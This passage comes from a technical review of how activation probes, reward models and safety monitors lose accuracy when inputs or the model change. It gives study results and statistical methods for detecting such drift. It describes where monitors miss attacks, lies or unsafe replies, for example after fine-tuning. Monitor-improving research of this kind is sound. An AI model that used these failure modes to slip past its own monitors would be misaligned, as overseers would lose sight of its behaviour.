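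Scoring each input by its highest-scoring ten-token window fixed most of the problem without any long training data. Training on long inputs worked slightly better for long attacks but took 22 times as much compute. Choosing a better type of probe helped far more than choosing the best of 100 random starts. Passing uncertain cases to a language model also helped. When the selected probe passed 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide.

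The selected probe, which uses the ten-token windows, still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. Some of the misses in the table may also come from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set on short inputs, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. Their main results compare error rates across kinds of input but don't include a measured distance for any of them.

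### How well one kind of text covers another

If the training data can't include every kind of text, a developer needs to know which kinds can substitute for others. Checkervarty (2026) measured this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

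Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the probes took Gemma-3-27B's representations as input. The tests used fourteen other datasets, each representing one kind of conversation. Those for the instructions concept included needless refusals and replies that contradict a supplied document. Probes trained on the test distributions reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 for every concept. Probes trained on 590 synthetic conversations, generated with prompts that described the kinds of test conversation, averaged 0.93–0.95 for high stakes, 0.86–0.91 for harm and 0.71–0.93 for instructions, depending on which model wrote the data.

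To find how much data a probe needs, Checkervarty fitted a curve to its AUROC after training on n conversations:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where L is the starting level, U is the level that the curve approaches and k sets its steepness. At n = m the probe has made half of its total gain, so m is called the *half-gain size*. The median was 22 conversations for high stakes and for harm, but 164 for instructions.

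Instructions might need more data because each kind of conversation is harder to learn, or because the kinds do not help with each other. To separate these explanations, Checkervarty trained probes on three versions of each synthetic set: only the tested kind, all kinds together, and all kinds except the tested one. Three statistics then measure coverage:

- R is the half-gain size with all kinds divided by the half-gain size with only the tested kind. It is 1 if any kind is as useful as any other. If only the tested kind helps, R equals the number of kinds.
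- G is the share of the gain that remains after removing the tested kind.
- T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and scored on the others.

The medians on synthetic data were as follows:

| Concept | Kinds | Half-gain size, tested kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 6 | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Harm | 4 | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
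| High stakes | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Learning a single kind takes similarly little data for every concept. Poor coverage accounts for 79% of the gap (on a log scale) between instructions and the other two concepts, and for 66% when the training conversations come from the real datasets. A developer can calculate T from a synthetic set alone, because each conversation comes with its label and kind, but T only covers the kinds the developer thought to include. With K kinds, the rule R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) predicted the measured R to within a factor of two for 12 of 14 kinds in real data and 8 of 13 in synthetic data.

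The study also shows that training on synthetic text lowers performance, and that more data does not close the gap. When the training conversations were real and of the tested kind, the fitted curves approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. With synthetic conversations of the same kind, the curves approached a median of 0.84 for instructions and about 0.95 for the other concepts. Prompts based on real samples raised this level by up to 0.23.

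Geometry alone was a poor guide to coverage. For each kind, Checkervarty computed the direction from one class mean to the other. These directions were nearly perpendicular under all three concepts, although the kinds covered each other well under high stakes and badly under instructions. A probe can still transfer between kinds whose directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the vectors have unit variance in every direction and the class means are ten standard deviations apart. Along a probe direction that has a cosine of 0.2 with the ideal one, the means are still two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

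Checkervarty also tested 118 ways of predicting a dataset's half-gain size from its representations and other simple properties. None predicted it better than the average half-gain size for the concept. With only fourteen datasets, the tests could have missed a moderately useful predictor. Half-gain size also measures how much data a probe needs, not how much accuracy it loses.

### When the model changes

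A probe can also fail when the model changes but the texts stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes and then updated the models in up to twelve ways. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%.

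The drop in AUROC also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, probes for personal information started at a median AUROC of 0.85 and fell by a median of 0.09. Probes that separate unsafe requests from similar-looking safe ones started at 0.99 and fell by a median of only 0.005.

The updated models usually still contained the information, since probes retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a smaller test, Duan passed unlabelled texts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a map from the new vectors back to the old ones. The map repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports similar behaviour during continued training, where probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. An affine map, which multiplies the vectors by a matrix and adds a constant vector, restored it in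 all nine cases.

After a model update, a frozen probe can drop to chance even though the Mahalanobis distance between the labelled texts and the outputs, both recomputed in the new model, stays the same. This is possible because Mahalanobis distance is unchanged by any invertible affine map. Comparing the same texts' vectors before and after the update would reveal the change.

### Drift alarms for deepfake speech

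*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test of alarms based on representations, because error rates and alarm rates are available for the same recordings. Its drift monitor covers four detectors that classify speech recordings as genuine or fake. Two detector designs, AASIST and MHFA, were each trained separately on two benchmarks, ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5.

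The monitor measures the Mahalanobis distance from a recording's 1,024-dimensional vector to the genuine training recordings and to the fake ones. It counts a recording as close to a group if the distance is below the 95th percentile for that group's training recordings. It passes recordings that are close to exactly one group and raises an alert for those close to both or neither.

The table gives each detector's equal error rate, which is its error at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common, followed by the share of recordings that triggered an alert:

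| Detector and training data | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, 2019 | 0.1%, 17.9% | 10.9%, 23.2% | 7.0%, 75.5% |
| MHFA, 2019 | 1.4%, 21.0% | 17.5%, 20.3% | 7.3%, 58.3% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 7.8%, 99.7% | 3.6%, 78.0% | 8.6%, 90.7% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 18.2%, 95.1% | 4.4%, 81.1% | 18.2%, 79.5% |

The alert rates did not rank the three test sets in the same order as the error rates for any of the four detectors. MHFA, which was trained on the 2019 benchmark, had an error rate almost thirteen times as high on ASVspoof 5 as on the 2019 benchmark, but its alert rate was slightly lower. The detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 triggered alerts on about 80% of that benchmark's test recordings, even though they made the fewest errors there.

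Prokeš and colleagues attribute those alerts to real differences within the benchmark, whose test recordings have new speakers, new methods of faking speech and varied audio compression. The thresholds may also be too strict, because they come from the recordings used to fit the covariances instead of held-out ones. The alert rate also depends on how the covariances are estimated. Strong shrinkage lowered it from 28.1% to 17.9% for the 2019 AASIST detector on its own benchmark, but raised it from 9.4% to 21.0% for the 2019 MHFA detector.

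Alerts on single recordings were more useful than the overall rates. The AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 32% of the fakes in that benchmark as genuine, but only 0.02% of the fakes got past both the detector and the monitor. Random alerts at the same overall rate would have let about 7% through. On the 2019 recordings, the monitor cut the same detector's accepted fakes from 59% to 0.15%, but it flagged 99.7% of all recordings, and random alerts at that rate would have done about as well.

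*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends treating Mahalanobis distance as a sign of how familiar an input is, not as a measure of confidence in the response. The speech results support this, since a detector can be right about unfamiliar recordings and wrong about familiar ones.

### Distance as a predictor of probe failure

Very few published studies test whether a distance between labelled text and new text predicts a probe's failure. Duan comes close by predicting which probes a model update will damage, using only information available before the update, such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. Adding features of the original model's representations, such as the distance between the two classes' means, raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC from 0.681 to 0.703.

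The predictions generalized well to unfamiliar types of update, with a rank correlation of 0.717, compared with 0.581 for the best table of past averages. For an unfamiliar model, the advantage was small (0.669 compared with 0.643). These results are useful for deciding which probes to recheck first, but the features describe how well the probe separated the classes before the update, not how far any new text lies from the labelled set.

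Bakker and Louizos measure such a distance for a single pair of datasets. They describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of training texts, called anchors, which lets a probe trained on one model work on another. Some of their probes predict whether a safety classifier would call a model's response unsafe. They trained these probes on responses to prompts from either BeaverTails, a curated set, or Toxic-chat, which contains real user conversations, and then tested them on the other dataset with a different model. The AUROC was 0.651 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 0.796 in the other direction. The new texts were further from their nearest anchors when the probes moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat.

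There were only two directions to compare, so the distance had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The result still shows that the choice of measure matters. MMD, Fréchet distance and the accuracy of a classifier that tells the datasets apart give the same value in both directions, so they could not explain why one was worse. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances can differ between directions because they depend on which dataset is the reference. Bakker and Louizos leave the prediction of failures to future work.

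Even a good distance measure would probably miss some failures. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. On long answers, the probes partly separated correct from incorrect answers when the training and test data matched, but largely failed to do so when they had been trained on different tasks. New linear probes trained on each task still worked well, so the vectors still contained information about correctness, but the relation between the two had changed. A distance computed from unlabelled vectors cannot detect that change.

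The other studies can substitute for part of the missing evidence. They show that particular detectors lost a lot of accuracy after particular changes, such as much longer inputs or a new type of lie. They can't show how much accuracy a detector loses at a given distance, and most of them use fixed datasets instead of successive outputs from a model in training. Some of the missing comparisons would need no new labels. Checkervarty has released the conversations and Hopkins and colleagues have released their datasets of lies, so researchers could measure the distance between each pair of conversation types or lie types and check whether detectors lost more accuracy where the distance was larger.

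## How to run the comparison

A comparison of labelled texts with a model's outputs can be misleading if the two sets differ in their prompts, length or format.

### Use the same prompts

If the labelled responses are about cooking and the new outputs are about code, most measures will report a large shift, even if the same model wrote both. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of responses, almost as much as the choice of model (41%).

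The developer should therefore give the current model the prompts from the labelled set, with the same sampling settings, and compare the responses prompt by prompt. Suppose that, along one direction, the vectors have a standard deviation of 3 between prompts and 1 between responses to the same prompt, and that training has moved the responses by 0.3. With one response to each of 400 prompts in each set, the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.22 if the two sets use different prompts and 0.07 if they use the same ones. The shift of 0.3 is 1.3 standard errors in the first case and 4.2 in the second.

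For MMD, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets the kernel to zero for any two responses to different prompts, which turns the squared MMD into an average over prompts. The test was meant to detect whether companies that sell access to a language model had secretly altered it. With about ten responses to each of 25 prompts, it had a median power of 77% against changes such as compressed weights. The kernel compared texts token by token, so this figure may not carry over to representations. Each prompt needs at least two responses in each set, which a preference pair provides.

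If users have also started asking different questions, the developer can measure the effect of that change separately by having one model answer both the old and new prompts.

### Take the vectors that the head receives

The developer should run both sets through the same frozen copy of the reward model or monitored model and record the vectors at the layer and token position that feed the head. Vectors from elsewhere may contain shifts that never reach the head, or miss shifts that do. Pooling and text formatting should also match the head's normal use.

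It is safer to use labelled texts that the reward model was not trained on. Training may have changed how the model represents the texts it was trained on, and that change could account for part of the measured shift.

### Match length and format

Language models represent length, so a change in length can move the vectors even if the content stays the same. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that a linear probe on a model's internal vectors can predict how many tokens of its response remain. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a probe for dubious claims about research methods had an AUROC of 0.92 on new subject areas. The dubious claims were shorter than the plausible ones, and removing the direction that best predicted length cut the AUROC to 0.79.

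Matching texts by length bin works better than pairing each text with one of almost the same length, because it discards less data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) used close pairing and had only 20 usable examples left. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, divided one set of prompts into 30 length bins and drew the same number from another set in each bin, which left 1,076 prompts per set. The developer should also report what share of outputs are longer than any labelled text, since these have no match.

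Differences in format can distort the comparison even when lengths match. Devbunova trained a probe to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. When a language model rewrote ordinary requests in a test format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. This fell to 7.2% after the probe was trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats. A classifier that distinguishes labelled texts from outputs could similarly rely on bullet points, and comparing bulleted texts only with other bulleted texts would reveal this.

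Matching can also remove a real warning sign. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers tend to be longer, and that length alone is often as good as more sophisticated methods at detecting made-up answers. The developer should therefore report the shift before and after matching.

### Run a null split for every measure

Chance differences between samples inflate any distance that cannot be negative, including the Fréchet distance. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) demonstrates this for the Wasserstein distance by repeatedly drawing two samples from the same distribution. The average distance fell as the samples grew but rose with the number of dimensions.

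A null split shows how much distance sampling alone produces, but only if its samples are about the same size as the real ones. With 5,000 labelled texts, 500 outputs and unit variance in each of 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between the two means averages 9.0 when there is no shift. Splitting the labelled set into halves of 2,500 gives only 3.3, so the real comparison would seem to show a shift. Comparing 500 random labelled texts with the other 4,500 gives 9.1, which is about right. Hung recommends a permutation test, which keeps the sample sizes automatically.

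The null split should also keep the prompts matched. With preference pairs, the developer can randomly assign one response from each pair to each half. If the two sets have different prompts, the developer should keep all responses to a prompt together when shuffling.

Hung suggests reporting the *excess*, which is the measured distance minus the average null distance, or zero if the difference is negative. A distance of 12 with a null average of 9 has an excess of 3. This correction is only rough. *DefaultShift* (2026), which subtracts a similar baseline for each prompt when comparing image generators, warns that the bias between two reference samples need not equal the bias between a reference sample and a new one. The two biases could differ, for example, if the outputs vary less than the labelled texts.

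Any fitted step, such as PCA or whitening, should use labelled texts that are left out of the rest of the comparison. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) reports false-alarm rates of 5–10% for a test in which every shuffle also changed the coordinates. Fitting the coordinates on one half of the data and testing on the other solves this problem, but leaves fewer texts for each step.

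### Report a size and an interval

A tiny p-value can come from a trivial difference. Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and got a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training sixes lean slightly further to the right, a difference the researchers found harmless when they checked it using labels.

An effect size with a confidence interval is more informative, but common ways of computing the interval can fail. Hung shows that the bootstrap, which recomputes a distance on random resamples of the data, reproduces the upward bias, so an interval for a distance can exclude zero when nothing has shifted. The developer should compare the interval with the null split instead of zero.

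Confidence intervals will also be too narrow if you treat ten responses to one prompt as ten independent observations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluating language models, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when calculations account for repeated samples of the same item. Resampling whole prompts rather than individual responses avoids this error.

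### Vary the coordinates and check the head's direction

The developer should repeat the measurements with raw, centred and whitened vectors, subtracting the labelled set's mean from both sets. They should also try several MMD bandwidths, such as a quarter, one and four times the median distance within the labelled set. These choices can change which of two batches appears to have moved further, so reporting only one result could hide a disagreement. If the shift is small in raw vectors but large after whitening, the outputs have probably moved along a direction in which the labelled texts barely vary. The developer should name one main measure in advance to avoid choosing the most convenient result afterwards.

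The shift along the head's direction has to be measured separately, because the overall distance can be large while the scores stay the same. For a linear head, this shift is the change in the average score. For other heads, the developer can compare the scores directly. If the average rises by 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and the labelled scores have a standard deviation of 2, the shift is 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.35. Matched prompts are useful for this measurement too, because a reward model's training does not fix the general level of its scores for a prompt.

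Tests on a model's outputs can also be more sensitive. Rabanser and colleagues applied many artificial shifts to images. With 1,000 new images, a test on an image classifier's class probabilities detected 70% of the shifts, while a separate classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 51%.

### How many outputs to compare at once

A larger batch, or *window*, makes a shift easier to detect but delays the result. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three open-source monitoring tools, using classifiers of aerial photographs. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on photographs from another collection. The paper then tests windows of 16, 32 and 64 photographs.

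Detection rates generally rose with window size but also depended on the method. The Cramér–von Mises test in Alibi-Detect had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 photographs, while the Hellinger distance in NannyML did poorly with small windows. Results for the same method could also vary with the classifier or the collection. The methods from the third tool, PyTorch-OOD, score one photograph at a time and separated old from new photographs only moderately, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77.

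*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) tested a wider range of windows on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the AUROC for telling shifted windows from unshifted ones with one of the paper's classifiers. For each class probability, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

| Window size | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on class probabilities | MMD on representations |
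|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

MMD stopped improving after 50 photographs, possibly because it used at most 1,000 reference photographs to save computing time. The other test used 49,000.

Both studies used images, so their window sizes may not suit text. To find a suitable size, a developer can add a known shift, such as a stock opening phrase, to held-out labelled texts and count how often windows of each size trigger an alarm with and without the shift.

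### When labels are the better purchase

Even a well-run comparison may not show whether accuracy has fallen. *When to Trust a PFN* tested detectors on 14 shifts in batches of 128 items, with thresholds set to give 5% false alarms on unshifted data. In seven of the shifts, accuracy fell by less than five percentage points or rose. MMD and nearest-neighbour distance each still raised an alarm on nearly every batch in five of those seven.

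Labels measure accuracy directly. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of labelled items needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 old items and 290 new ones. If a comparison takes an annotator two minutes, 290 take just under ten hours. A fall to 60% needs only about 80 per group, but a fall to 75% needs about 1,090. If the developer already knows the old accuracy precisely from a large test set, about 140 new labels are enough to detect a fall to 70%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a sample-size formula for comparing two language models on the same test.

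This calculation doesn't depend on a layer, bandwidth or choice of coordinates. A few hundred labels are therefore more useful than a more elaborate distance for deciding whether to keep using a reward model. Distances are more useful between these checks, because they take little enough compute to run on every batch and can show when to collect more labels.

Labelling a random sample of outputs works badly for rare behaviour. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 290 will usually contain no harmful outputs, so you can't use it to estimate how many a monitor misses.

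### Choose outputs to label without biasing the estimate

A developer can use a distance to find errors with fewer labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the new data from the old, then labelling the items it most confidently identifies as new. But accuracy on the most unusual outputs doesn't measure accuracy on the whole batch. *Active Testing* (2021) likewise notes that estimating a model's error from the items it is least certain of tends to give too high a figure.

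To avoid this bias, the developer can choose outputs at random with known, unequal probabilities and give each error a weight of one over its probability. With N outputs in the batch, the estimated error rate is

(1/N) · Σ eᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the labelled outputs, eᵢ is 1 if the head is wrong about output i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of choosing that output. The estimate is unbiased as long as every output has some chance of selection.

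Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are far from the labelled set, and that the head is wrong about 40% of these and 5% of the rest. The true error rate is 8.5%. If the developer labels 150 outputs from each group, the expected number of errors is 67.5 out of 300, an unweighted error rate of 22.5%. The far outputs had a 15% chance of selection and the others 1.67%, so their weights, the inverses of these chances, are 6.7 and 60. The weighted estimate averages 8.5%.

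The choice of probabilities also affects precision:

| 300 labels | Standard error, whole batch | Standard error, far outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen uniformly | 1.6 points | About 9 points |
| 60 far, 240 near | 1.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 150 far, 150 near | 1.7 points | 4.0 points |

Labelling more of the far outputs gives the developer a much better estimate of how the head performs on unfamiliar text. It improves the estimate of the overall error rate only slightly, and labelling too many of them makes that estimate worse.

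The estimate becomes very noisy if the distance is a poor guide to errors. A single error in an output that had a one-in-1,000 chance of selection adds ten percentage points to the estimate for this batch. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, saw this kind of failure in survey data, where choosing whom to ask by a model's poorly estimated uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing uniformly. Their remedy is to mix the unequal probabilities with uniform ones, in a proportion estimated from the data. If the developer instead averages the two sets of probabilities equally, no weight can be more than twice the uniform weight, and a single error in the example adds at most 0.67 percentage points.

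If the developer picks outputs one at a time and lets earlier labels guide later choices, the weights need a further correction. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use an established estimator that averages Vₘeₘ over the M labelled outputs, where eₘ is the error on the m-th choice and

Vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1).

Here qₘ is the probability that the developer picked that output from those still unlabelled. If the developer always picks uniformly at random, each weight is 1.

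They also reduce the noise by using cheap labels from another model. For a reward model, a language model could judge every output, giving each a provisional error ẽ. The developer then replaces eₘ in the average with eₘ − λ(ẽₘ − ē), where ē is the mean provisional error over the whole batch and λ is a constant such as ½ or 1. The correction averages zero, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the language model is often wrong, but it becomes more precise only if the provisional errors track the real ones well enough. The experiments covered tabular data and images, not reward models.

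The developer should keep the distances and the estimated error rate for every batch checked this way. After enough batches, these records will show whether any of the distances predicts errors for this reward model or monitor.
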